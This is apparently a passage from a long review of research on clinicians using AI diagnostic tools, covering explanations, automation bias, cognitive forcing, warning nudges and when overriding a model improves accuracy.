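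The heatmaps made the models' bias visible. In an example from University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map for the age-biased model highlighted the patient's bones, whose density changes with age, but not the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which is a lung disease. An explanation can therefore accurately reveal an obvious fault in a model and still fail to change the clinician's decision. The experiment tested only one kind of explanation and used models from 2022, so it doesn't show whether a better design would work.

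Later evidence on heatmaps is limited but consistent with this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, which was not a significant further improvement. Many developers never run such a test. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in full, and 84 of them had no evaluation with users.

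### Three ways to explain a diagnosis

Language models make it easy to change the form of an explanation. In a 2026 experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

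Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group, 7.2 above the group given only a diagnosis and 9.7 above the group given a list. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to doctors being better able to judge advice when they can follow its reasoning.

Part of the advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. Its diagnosis was then right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. The step-by-step group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for these differences. But it had no significant advantage when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases it scored 94%, and the group with a list scored 96%.

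When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4's advice in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 31% with the bare diagnosis, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them reject bad advice. With the list of diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and only four to seven of the 20 cases had a wrong leading diagnosis, so the 80% may partly reflect mistakes that were hard to spot.

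Still, the result casts some doubt on the FDA's assumption, in its guidance, that a list of options leaves the judgment to the doctor. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named possibilities take the list to be complete and stop looking for others.

### The case against explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, warns in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a separate explanation of a complex model can give false reassurance. She argues that the explanation can't match the model perfectly, because a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. She recommends using an interpretable model instead, like the additive one for pneumonia.

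In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam point out that a heatmap shows where a model found something useful but not what it found. A bright patch over the lung could mean the model detected pneumonia or merely the edge of a medical device, and a doctor tends to assume whichever explanation makes sense to her. They would rather have developers test models thoroughly on many groups of patients than reassure doctors about single predictions. Doctors already prescribe acetaminophen without fully understanding how it works, because trials have shown that it relieves pain.

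Rudin's worry remains even though SHAP values, when calculated exactly, add up to the model's output for every patient. Many different models could produce the same three contributions for one patient, so the doctor still couldn't say what the model would predict if the lactate fell by half.

A better reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that validation measures an AI's accuracy across a group of patients. A doctor who knows that an AI is right in 80% of cases still has to decide whether her patient is in the other 20%. Explanations could in principle help with this, and sometimes did in the AICare study. But post hoc explanations have so far made little difference in the two experiments that measured how people responded to wrong advice. Those experiments are the most important tests of whether explanations can serve as a safeguard at the bedside.

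Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults. Developers are better placed to use them because they have weeks to investigate a strange pattern, whereas a doctor has minutes. An explanation can also help a clinician avoid counting evidence twice, though a list of the model's inputs would be enough for that.

### Uncertainty, silence and old data

A display can help clinicians judge how far to trust a prediction. One surgeon in the heart-surgery unit asked Barry and colleagues for confidence intervals, though another warned that too wide a range becomes "too much".

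A range is most useful when it affects the decision. Suppose doctors treat patients whose risk is above 20%, and the model's estimate is 25%. If the plausible range is 22% to 28%, the advice is the same across the range. If it is 10% to 45%, another test could change the decision and may be worth the delay. Even a narrow range leaves a different kind of uncertainty, because nobody can say which 25 of 100 such patients will fall ill. Barry and colleagues suggest distinguishing uncertainty that more data could reduce from uncertainty that it could not, which a single bar around the estimate would not do.

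When the uncertainty is too great, the software can abstain (give no prediction), so that the clinician doesn't see a number that looks more reliable than it is. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend suppressing written advice if the system can't find specific evidence to support it. But busy staff may assume that a patient without a prediction is safe, as they might with the patients whom CHARTwatch never flagged. The system should therefore state that it has made no prediction and give the reason. The hospital also has to check which patients receive no predictions. If the model abstains mostly on patients with rare conditions, clinicians get no help with the hardest cases.

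Warnings about missing and old data are simpler. In the heart-surgery unit, nurses could fall behind on charting during busy shifts, and one surgeon pointed out that some vital signs might be hours old. A clinician who had worked elsewhere recalled sepsis alerts that arrived about four hours after the change that caused them. Barry and colleagues therefore propose a warning whenever a prediction lacks data or relies on data older than a set limit. Unlike a SHAP value, a note such as "lactate: 11 hours old" identifies a problem that a nurse can check and correct by repeating the test.

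The evidence for all three displays consists mostly of requests and reasoning. Barry and colleagues recorded what staff wanted but did not test whether it would improve their decisions. Data warnings are still a good place to start because they are easy to produce and verify. Staff could start ignoring them if they appeared beside every prediction, so a hospital would need to limit them to values that could change the result.

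### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that explaining a recommendation comes too late, because the user has already seen an answer and has little reason to think through the alternatives. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses which hypotheses to consider and the software sets out the evidence for and against each one, without recommending any.

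For a patient who is short of breath, the screen might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Fever; cloudy patch in one lung | No cough |
| Heart failure | Swollen legs; earlier heart attack | Normal BNP |

The doctor could add a third hypothesis, such as a blood clot in the lung, and ask for the evidence on it. QMR worked in a similar way when a physician entered her own diagnosis for critique. GPT-4, by contrast, chose and ordered the five diagnoses on Spitzer and colleagues' list, so the poor results for that list are not direct evidence against Miller's proposal.

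Evaluative AI has its own problems. A hurried doctor might examine only the hypothesis she favors and read the evidence against it carelessly. The software's designers decide what counts as evidence and how much of it to show, which can influence her almost as strongly as a recommendation. A language model can produce a persuasive case for nearly any diagnosis, so each piece of evidence would need a link to the test result or note it came from.

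The most serious objection is that withholding the AI's answer may harm patients. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, and newer models are much stronger. If the software's best guess is usually better than the doctor's, hiding it is justified only when her own reasoning catches enough of its errors to make up for the good advice she never sees. A hospital could reveal the guess after she has committed to a view, which is a form of cognitive forcing. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and barely helped afterwards. Revealing the guess later may therefore best protect a doctor's independence, but she may also learn least from the AI that way.

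## Can clinicians tell when the AI is wrong, and what helps them?

Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes users think for themselves, and designers use it to counter automation bias. A clinician with this bias may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. In both cases, she is no longer checking the AI as HCAI and regulators expect her to.

### How over-reliance arises

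Anchoring is the influence of a first piece of information on later judgments. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at an X-ray notices the features that fit that diagnosis and may stop looking once she has found some. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) offered anchoring as an explanation for the results of an experiment with 265 physicians in the US and Canada. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with accompanying advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI.

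Wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses much less accurate, and equally so whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. Radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at resisting it, so a doctor who says she distrusts AI is not necessarily more careful with it. Individuals also differed widely, so protection against wrong advice depends a good deal on which clinician receives it. Among radiologists, 28% rejected all the wrong advice they received and another 28% got every one of those cases wrong. Among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, the figures were 17% and 42%.

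Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice. Software that automatically displays its output reverses that order.

Clinicians may also search less carefully when they expect the software to search for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and its test set contained far more errors than usual, but the result is a reason for concern about systems like CHARTwatch, which did not flag most of the patients who later died or needed intensive care.

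Deferring to an AI is sometimes rational. Suppose a doctor classifies heart sounds as normal or abnormal and is right 80% of the time. The manufacturer tells her that its AI is right 96% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 recordings, the AI will be right and the doctor wrong 192 times (0.96 × 0.20), and the doctor will be right and the AI wrong 32 times (0.80 × 0.04). The AI is therefore right in 192 of the 224 cases where they disagree, or 86%. If she has no other evidence, she will be right most often if she always accepts the AI's answer.

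If a fault cuts the AI's accuracy to 50%, the disagreements in which the AI is right fall from 192 to 100, and those in which the doctor is right rise from 32 to 400. Deferring to the AI is then right in only 20% of disagreements. The screen looks the same as before, so the doctor needs either up-to-date information about the AI's accuracy or separate evidence about the patient to know that she should stop deferring.

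The opposite mistake is to reject correct advice, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them an answer with citations from CORA, a language-model system, and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

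| | Cases | Ended with the right answer | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64%) | 61 |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) | 17 |

The doctors were about equally good at taking correct advice and at resisting wrong advice. But because CORA was usually right, they lost 61 correct answers by not taking its correct advice and only 17 by following its wrong advice. Simply making them more suspicious of CORA could have lowered their accuracy. The counts don't show which mistake is worse for patients, since that depends on what a doctor would do after each wrong answer.

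### Planted errors on mammograms

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. For every image, the researchers chose a category and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

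| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three experience groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would conclude that novices with AI read mammograms as well as specialists do. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly. That group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Very experienced readers typically avoided the error in five or six of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions, and inexperienced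 readers in two or three. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that rated an image as more dangerous than it was.

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment does not show how far wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from its normal level. The radiologists also disagreed with the reference rating about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right, so they would probably have made some of their errors on the images with wrong suggestions anyway. But these limitations are too small to explain the fall in accuracy from 80% to 20%.

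Experts can sometimes resist an AI's errors completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without an AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Specialist review can therefore be a safeguard for some tasks, while a trainee's review of the same image may add very little. Hospitals that require a clinician to review AI output usually need to specify how experienced that clinician must be.

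### Doctors trained to be critical

Training doctors and letting them choose whether to consult the AI could both help them catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who were free to make that choice and had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

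The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a random half of the physicians, the recommendations were free of errors. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the reasoning, including the choice of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

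| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors lowered the average this much even though some doctors never saw them.

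This result suggests that trained doctors who are free to ignore the AI do not reliably filter out its mistakes. The study cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so we cannot tell whether a source that is wrong half the time is worse than no source.

A general course may also be the wrong kind of training, because it can teach a doctor that language models make mistakes but not which mistakes a particular system makes. Gaube and colleagues suggest a calibration phase in which clinicians work through selected cases that reveal a system's strengths and weaknesses before they use it on patients. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, ten perfect suggestions prepared the readers to trust an unreliable system.

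### An AI that gets worse

The Lahore and Cologne experiments tested whether doctors catch individual errors. A clinician who works with an AI every day must also notice when the whole system has started to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities at once in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

Schlicker and colleagues had 48 German-speaking participants listen to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after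 that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so guessing would have given about 50%. Half of the participants also classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided judgments did not fall significantly, so fatigue or harder recordings can't explain the decline.

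Few people noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it afterwards without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the last block, anyone who had worked out what was happening could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of every recommendation.

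The early decline was hard to see. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would expect to disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings, four of the next ten and five of the third ten. The procedure, as Schlicker and colleagues describe it, didn't tell participants whether they or the AI had been right, and an extra disagreement or two could easily be chance. But in the last block, the doctor would disagree with the AI on about eight out of ten. By then, participants had lost confidence in their own classifications, even though their unaided accuracy had held up. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure.

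Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. In the first block, participants scored 81% when the AI alone would have scored 90%. In the other three, they beat the failing AI but did worse than they had without it. They were close to useless at detecting a malfunction, but they did provide some protection. In the last block they averaged 58%, while someone who followed every recommendation would have scored zero.

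The study's artificial setting is a bigger limitation than its many student participants. Participants could not examine the patient, and an AI that is wrong ten times in a row is an unusual fault. A subtler fault would presumably be harder to notice. The number of students matters less because more experienced participants did not do detectably better, although with 11 experienced doctors the study could have missed a difference.

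### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing in its usual form works like this:

1. The clinician examines the case while the software hides its output.
2. She records her own judgment and how sure she is of it.
3. The software shows its output.
4. If the two differ, she looks at the evidence again.
5. She records a final decision.

When clinicians judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, that answer can't anchor their initial judgment. Having to write the judgment down makes them look for evidence, and makes it harder to believe afterwards that they had agreed with the AI all along. It also makes any disagreement visible. The hospital can use the record of both answers to count how often the AI corrected a doctor and how often it misled one.

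Schlicker and colleagues expected the procedure to help, and they cite two studies with encouraging results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. In 2025, de Jong and colleagues reported a similar benefit from explanations that leave part of the reasoning to the user.

In the heart-sound experiment, the 24 participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation did no better overall than the 24 who saw it first. In the last block, where a benefit was most needed, those who answered first did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65%. Scores varied so much within each group that this gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. It is better evidence against a large benefit.

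The participants who answered first formed independent judgments that were about as good as before. They went wrong when they had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. Cognitive forcing shows doctors that they disagree with the AI but gives them no evidence about who is right. A doctor who believes the AI is 96% accurate will then reasonably defer to it, for the reason shown in the earlier calculation.

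The dermatology study supports the same conclusion. All of its doctors answered before they saw CORA's answer, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. They abandoned 15 of 23 when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, but they suggest that committing to an answer first offers little protection against a wrong AI answer that looks well supported.

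A clinician's change of mind is also hard to interpret. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's. Those who changed the rating gave mixed reasons, sometimes that the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A resident may therefore feel surer of a rating without having looked at the image again.

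*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if physicians see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. The team, led by Xuhai Xu (not Wei Xu, who wrote the HCAI principles), asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs each. Some answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion first, answered, and then reconsidered with it hidden. The order made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final diagnoses.

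The team bases its case for letting doctors answer first on a different measure, the share of physicians who were "deferential", meaning they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations from a language model, showing the AI's answer first raised this share by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes that doctors' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* similarly reports that making users offer a hypothesis before they see a suggestion might be more effective.

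The evidence for this is thin. Xuhai Xu's team divided the physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so 19 points represents three or four people. The label "deferential" is also unreliable. Without AI, these physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and each saw two or three wrong AI suggestions on average. A physician who ignored the AI completely would have about a three-in-four chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and could then be labeled deferential.

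The same low starting point weakens the team's more reassuring finding, that wrong suggestions had almost no effect. The physicians would have missed nearly nine in ten without any advice, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues found in another trial that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so this trial also gives no clear reason to insist on one order. Cognitive forcing may still be worth the extra time for other reasons, such as the record it creates and the practice it gives doctors in working unaided. But a hospital that adopts it should not assume that it has solved automation bias.

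### Warning doctors about a particular answer

If doctors struggle to decide who is right, software could help by flagging AI answers that may be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open. The trial resembled the group's earlier one. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

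Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also received a two-part nudge. The first part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and was intended to give them realistic expectations. For the second part, three language models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy in each case, and the screen showed their average rating as a number and as a traffic light.

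Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, and a hospital could add such ratings to existing software fairly easily. However, the score combines cases with sound and flawed recommendations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rejecting errors rather than accepting good advice more readily.

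The traffic light is more than a "nudge" because it gives the doctor new information, a second opinion from three other AIs, which cognitive forcing does not. The statement about benchmark accuracy probably contributed less. In the heart-sound experiment, a high accuracy figure didn't help participants spot errors and may have made them more deferential to the AI. The trial tested the traffic light and the statement together, so it can't show which contributed more.

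Planted errors also make the traffic light look better than it may be in practice. Because the researchers inserted the mistakes, there was no particular reason for the three models that rated the recommendations to make the same ones. A mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a gap in the medical literature or a misleading detail in the case, which could lead other models to make it too. The light would then be green, and a doctor who had rightly doubted the recommendation might accept it. Before relying on such a system, a hospital would need to test it on errors that the AI had actually made.

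If the nudge works as hoped, the clinician becomes a better safeguard because other software flags where she should look. This design is reasonable, but the safeguard then depends partly on the warning system, which can also fail.

### Why the experiments disagree

Wrong advice misled nearly everyone in the mammogram experiment but none of the very experienced readers in the aneurysm study. The experiments differed in the task, how often the advice was wrong, and what else participants could use to check it.

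| Experiment | Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Other evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Diagnose chest X-rays | 25% | A short patient history |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Rate mammograms | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | The image |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnose written cases | 50% in one group | Conventional references |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Classify heart sounds | 10%, rising to 100% | Age group, sex and a picture of the sound |
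| Xuhai Xu and colleagues | Diagnose skin photographs | About 21% | The photograph |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answer dermatology questions | About 12% | Cited passages |

How easily clinicians can spot an AI error depends on the task. Gaube and colleagues found especially large effects on X-rays involving known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs, where doctors often miss disease even without AI. Doctors are therefore least likely to catch the AI's mistakes in cases where they would have struggled alone and most want help.

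Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a radiologist would get from a system in clinical use, so the total harm in practice should be much smaller than in the mammogram experiment. However, radiologists in practice could miss a larger share of the errors that do occur, because someone who sees one error a month has fewer chances to become suspicious than someone who sees one every few minutes, and may have stopped checking.

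Unnecessary overrides also matter more when the AI rarely makes errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 of 100 cases, and a doctor catches one of those errors but wrongly rejects 5 of the 98 correct answers. She has prevented one mistake and added five. To be a safeguard, clinicians have to be selective about when they override a very accurate AI, and general skepticism won't make them so.

Clinicians on a ward usually have more evidence than the participants in these experiments. A doctor can examine the patient, repeat a blood test, ask a nurse what has changed, or wait an hour and look again. At St. Michael's, staff members' worries added information to the model's predictions. But doctors on a ward also face interruptions, fatigue and the needs of other patients, and may not have time to collect the evidence that would expose an error. None of the experiments in the table measured the net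 effect of these influences, because none involved patients whose care depended on the answer.

The case of the Epic Sepsis Model suggests that what clinicians see at the bedside does not help them notice that a system performs badly overall. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked its predictions across 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and was wrong in about 88% of its alerts. Doctors and nurses may have corrected many of those errors one patient at a time, but they could not have counted the patients for whom no alert appeared.

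## Do a clinician and an AI together decide better than either alone?

Long before hospitals had AI, psychologists collected evidence against giving clinicians the final say on predictions. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, often with colleagues, while in the statistical method, a formula or table combines them and always gives the same answer for the same facts.

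Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recount that Meehl found about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. After a correction to one study, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. In a 1941 study, for example, both methods were used to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. A scale that added up 30 items put about 81% of the patients in the right one of five categories, while the psychiatric staff managed about 45%. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the psychiatrists had noticed useful things, but adding up the items gave more accurate predictions than the staff's judgment.

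William Grove later gathered 136 studies of predictions about health and behavior. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl could not name a field where clinicians should expect to be more accurate. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) combined 31 studies covering 45,673 judgments about whether people would offend again, and the tools predicted better than unaided judgment.

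Grove and Meehl also object to using both methods, which many supporters of human-AI collaboration would propose today, because the two can disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him. It has to choose one prediction, and it makes sense to follow the method that is right more often. They also reject the argument that statistics don't apply because every patient is unique, since a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds would not accept being told only that he is an individual.

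Clinicians compare more favorably with prediction models in studies from medicine. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' forecasts with those of prediction models. The models had a median AUC of 0.73 and the doctors 0.71. In 124 direct comparisons, the models were significantly better in 31, the doctors in 35, and neither in 58. Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence that doctors and models perform equally well, but it doesn't show the large advantage for models that Meehl's followers would expect.

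The models were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration. Doctors may therefore be good at judging which of two patients is sicker but less good at estimating how likely either is to die. For diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mainly to different thresholds. A doctor who misses fewer cases than a rule but orders more tests may simply be more cautious.

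### Broken legs

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the formula, because broken legs are too rare to be accounted for in it, and anyone can see that he will probably stay home.

Clinicians also face broken-leg cases, in which a person knows something decisive that the model doesn't. A model might predict a 90% chance that a patient will go home tomorrow, while her nurse knows that the patient can't climb stairs and that the elevator in her building is out of order. Such cases are the best argument for interpretive control, because the nurse needs only this extra knowledge and the power to act on it, even if the model is better at weighing ordinary evidence.

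Many facts seem to justify overriding a formula but don't. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded that clinicians who can override a formula do so too often, and that they are wrong more often than right when they do. A doctor may override a low risk score because the patient "looks unwell", but many patients who look unwell recover, and the score may already reflect what the doctor sees.

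Language models also reduce the number of decisive facts that only a person knows. A language model that reads the chart can use a nurse's note about the elevator, which an older risk model can't. People would still know things nobody has written down, such as a change in how the patient breathes or something the patient's daughter mentioned in the corridor. Grove and Meehl would put some of this into the formula too, since they accept a clinician's rating or a nurse's description as an input, as the 1941 scale did. The clinician would then supply her observations and the formula would weight them, but she couldn't correct the result in a case like the broken leg.

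### When overriding pays

For a yes-or-no question, simple arithmetic shows when overrides help. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. The clinician overrides it at rate *f* when it is right and at rate *r* when it is wrong. Since there are only two answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one. The final decision is therefore correct when the AI is right and she leaves it alone, or when it is wrong and she overrides it:

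joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

This is higher than *a*, the AI's accuracy alone, only if the errors she corrects outnumber those she adds:

(1 − *a*)*r* > *af*

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9) and the clinician corrects half of its errors (*r* = 0.5). In 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 of the AI's 100 errors, so she improves on its accuracy only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 50 of its 900 correct answers. This means *f*, the share of correct answers she overrides, must be below about 5.6%. Joint accuracy rises to 93.2% if *f* is 2% but falls to 86% if *f* is 10%, even though she corrects half of the AI's errors in both cases.

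The condition can also be written as *r*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). This means the clinician must be many times more likely to override a wrong answer than a right one, and the required ratio rises with the AI's accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Highest *f* that still helps, if she catches half of the errors | How many times likelier an override must be when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
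| 90% | 5.6% | 9 |
| 95% | 2.6% | 19 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 99 |

The last column defines a broken leg precisely, as a fact that a clinician would come across far more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. A fairly good reason is enough to justify overriding an AI with 70% accuracy, but overriding one with 99% accuracy requires something close to proof. A clinician who keeps overriding on the same strength of evidence after the model improves may therefore lower accuracy, even though she is no worse at her job.

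In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists were correct on 82.3% of images when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. At those rates, they would have been more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI was weak. With an AI that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would have been about 71%, slightly above the AI's. With one that was right 90% of the time, it would have been about 79%, well below the AI's.

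An AI's accuracy also varies from case to case. If it reports calibrated probabilities, a clinician can see that modest evidence is enough to overrule an answer given with 60% confidence, while one given with 99% confidence requires a great deal. If she sees only a single accuracy figure for the whole system, she can't see this variation and is more likely to be equally skeptical of every answer.

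The formula counts every error equally, which doctors shouldn't do. Suppose an AI advises against treating 1,000 patients, and 30 of them need treatment. A doctor who catches 15 of the 30 can treat up to 15 of the other 970 by mistake without increasing the number of errors. But if the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, as in the earlier example, she can treat up to 135 of them by mistake without leaving patients worse off on balance. Her overrides could therefore lower accuracy and still do good. Overrides that cancel treatment have to meet a stricter standard, because each wrong cancellation does nine times as much harm as a right one prevents.

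### Three trials with GPT-4

Three randomized trials tested whether doctors do better on written cases when they use a language model. All three used versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and current models are much stronger.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual references, and the others had only the references. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the AI.

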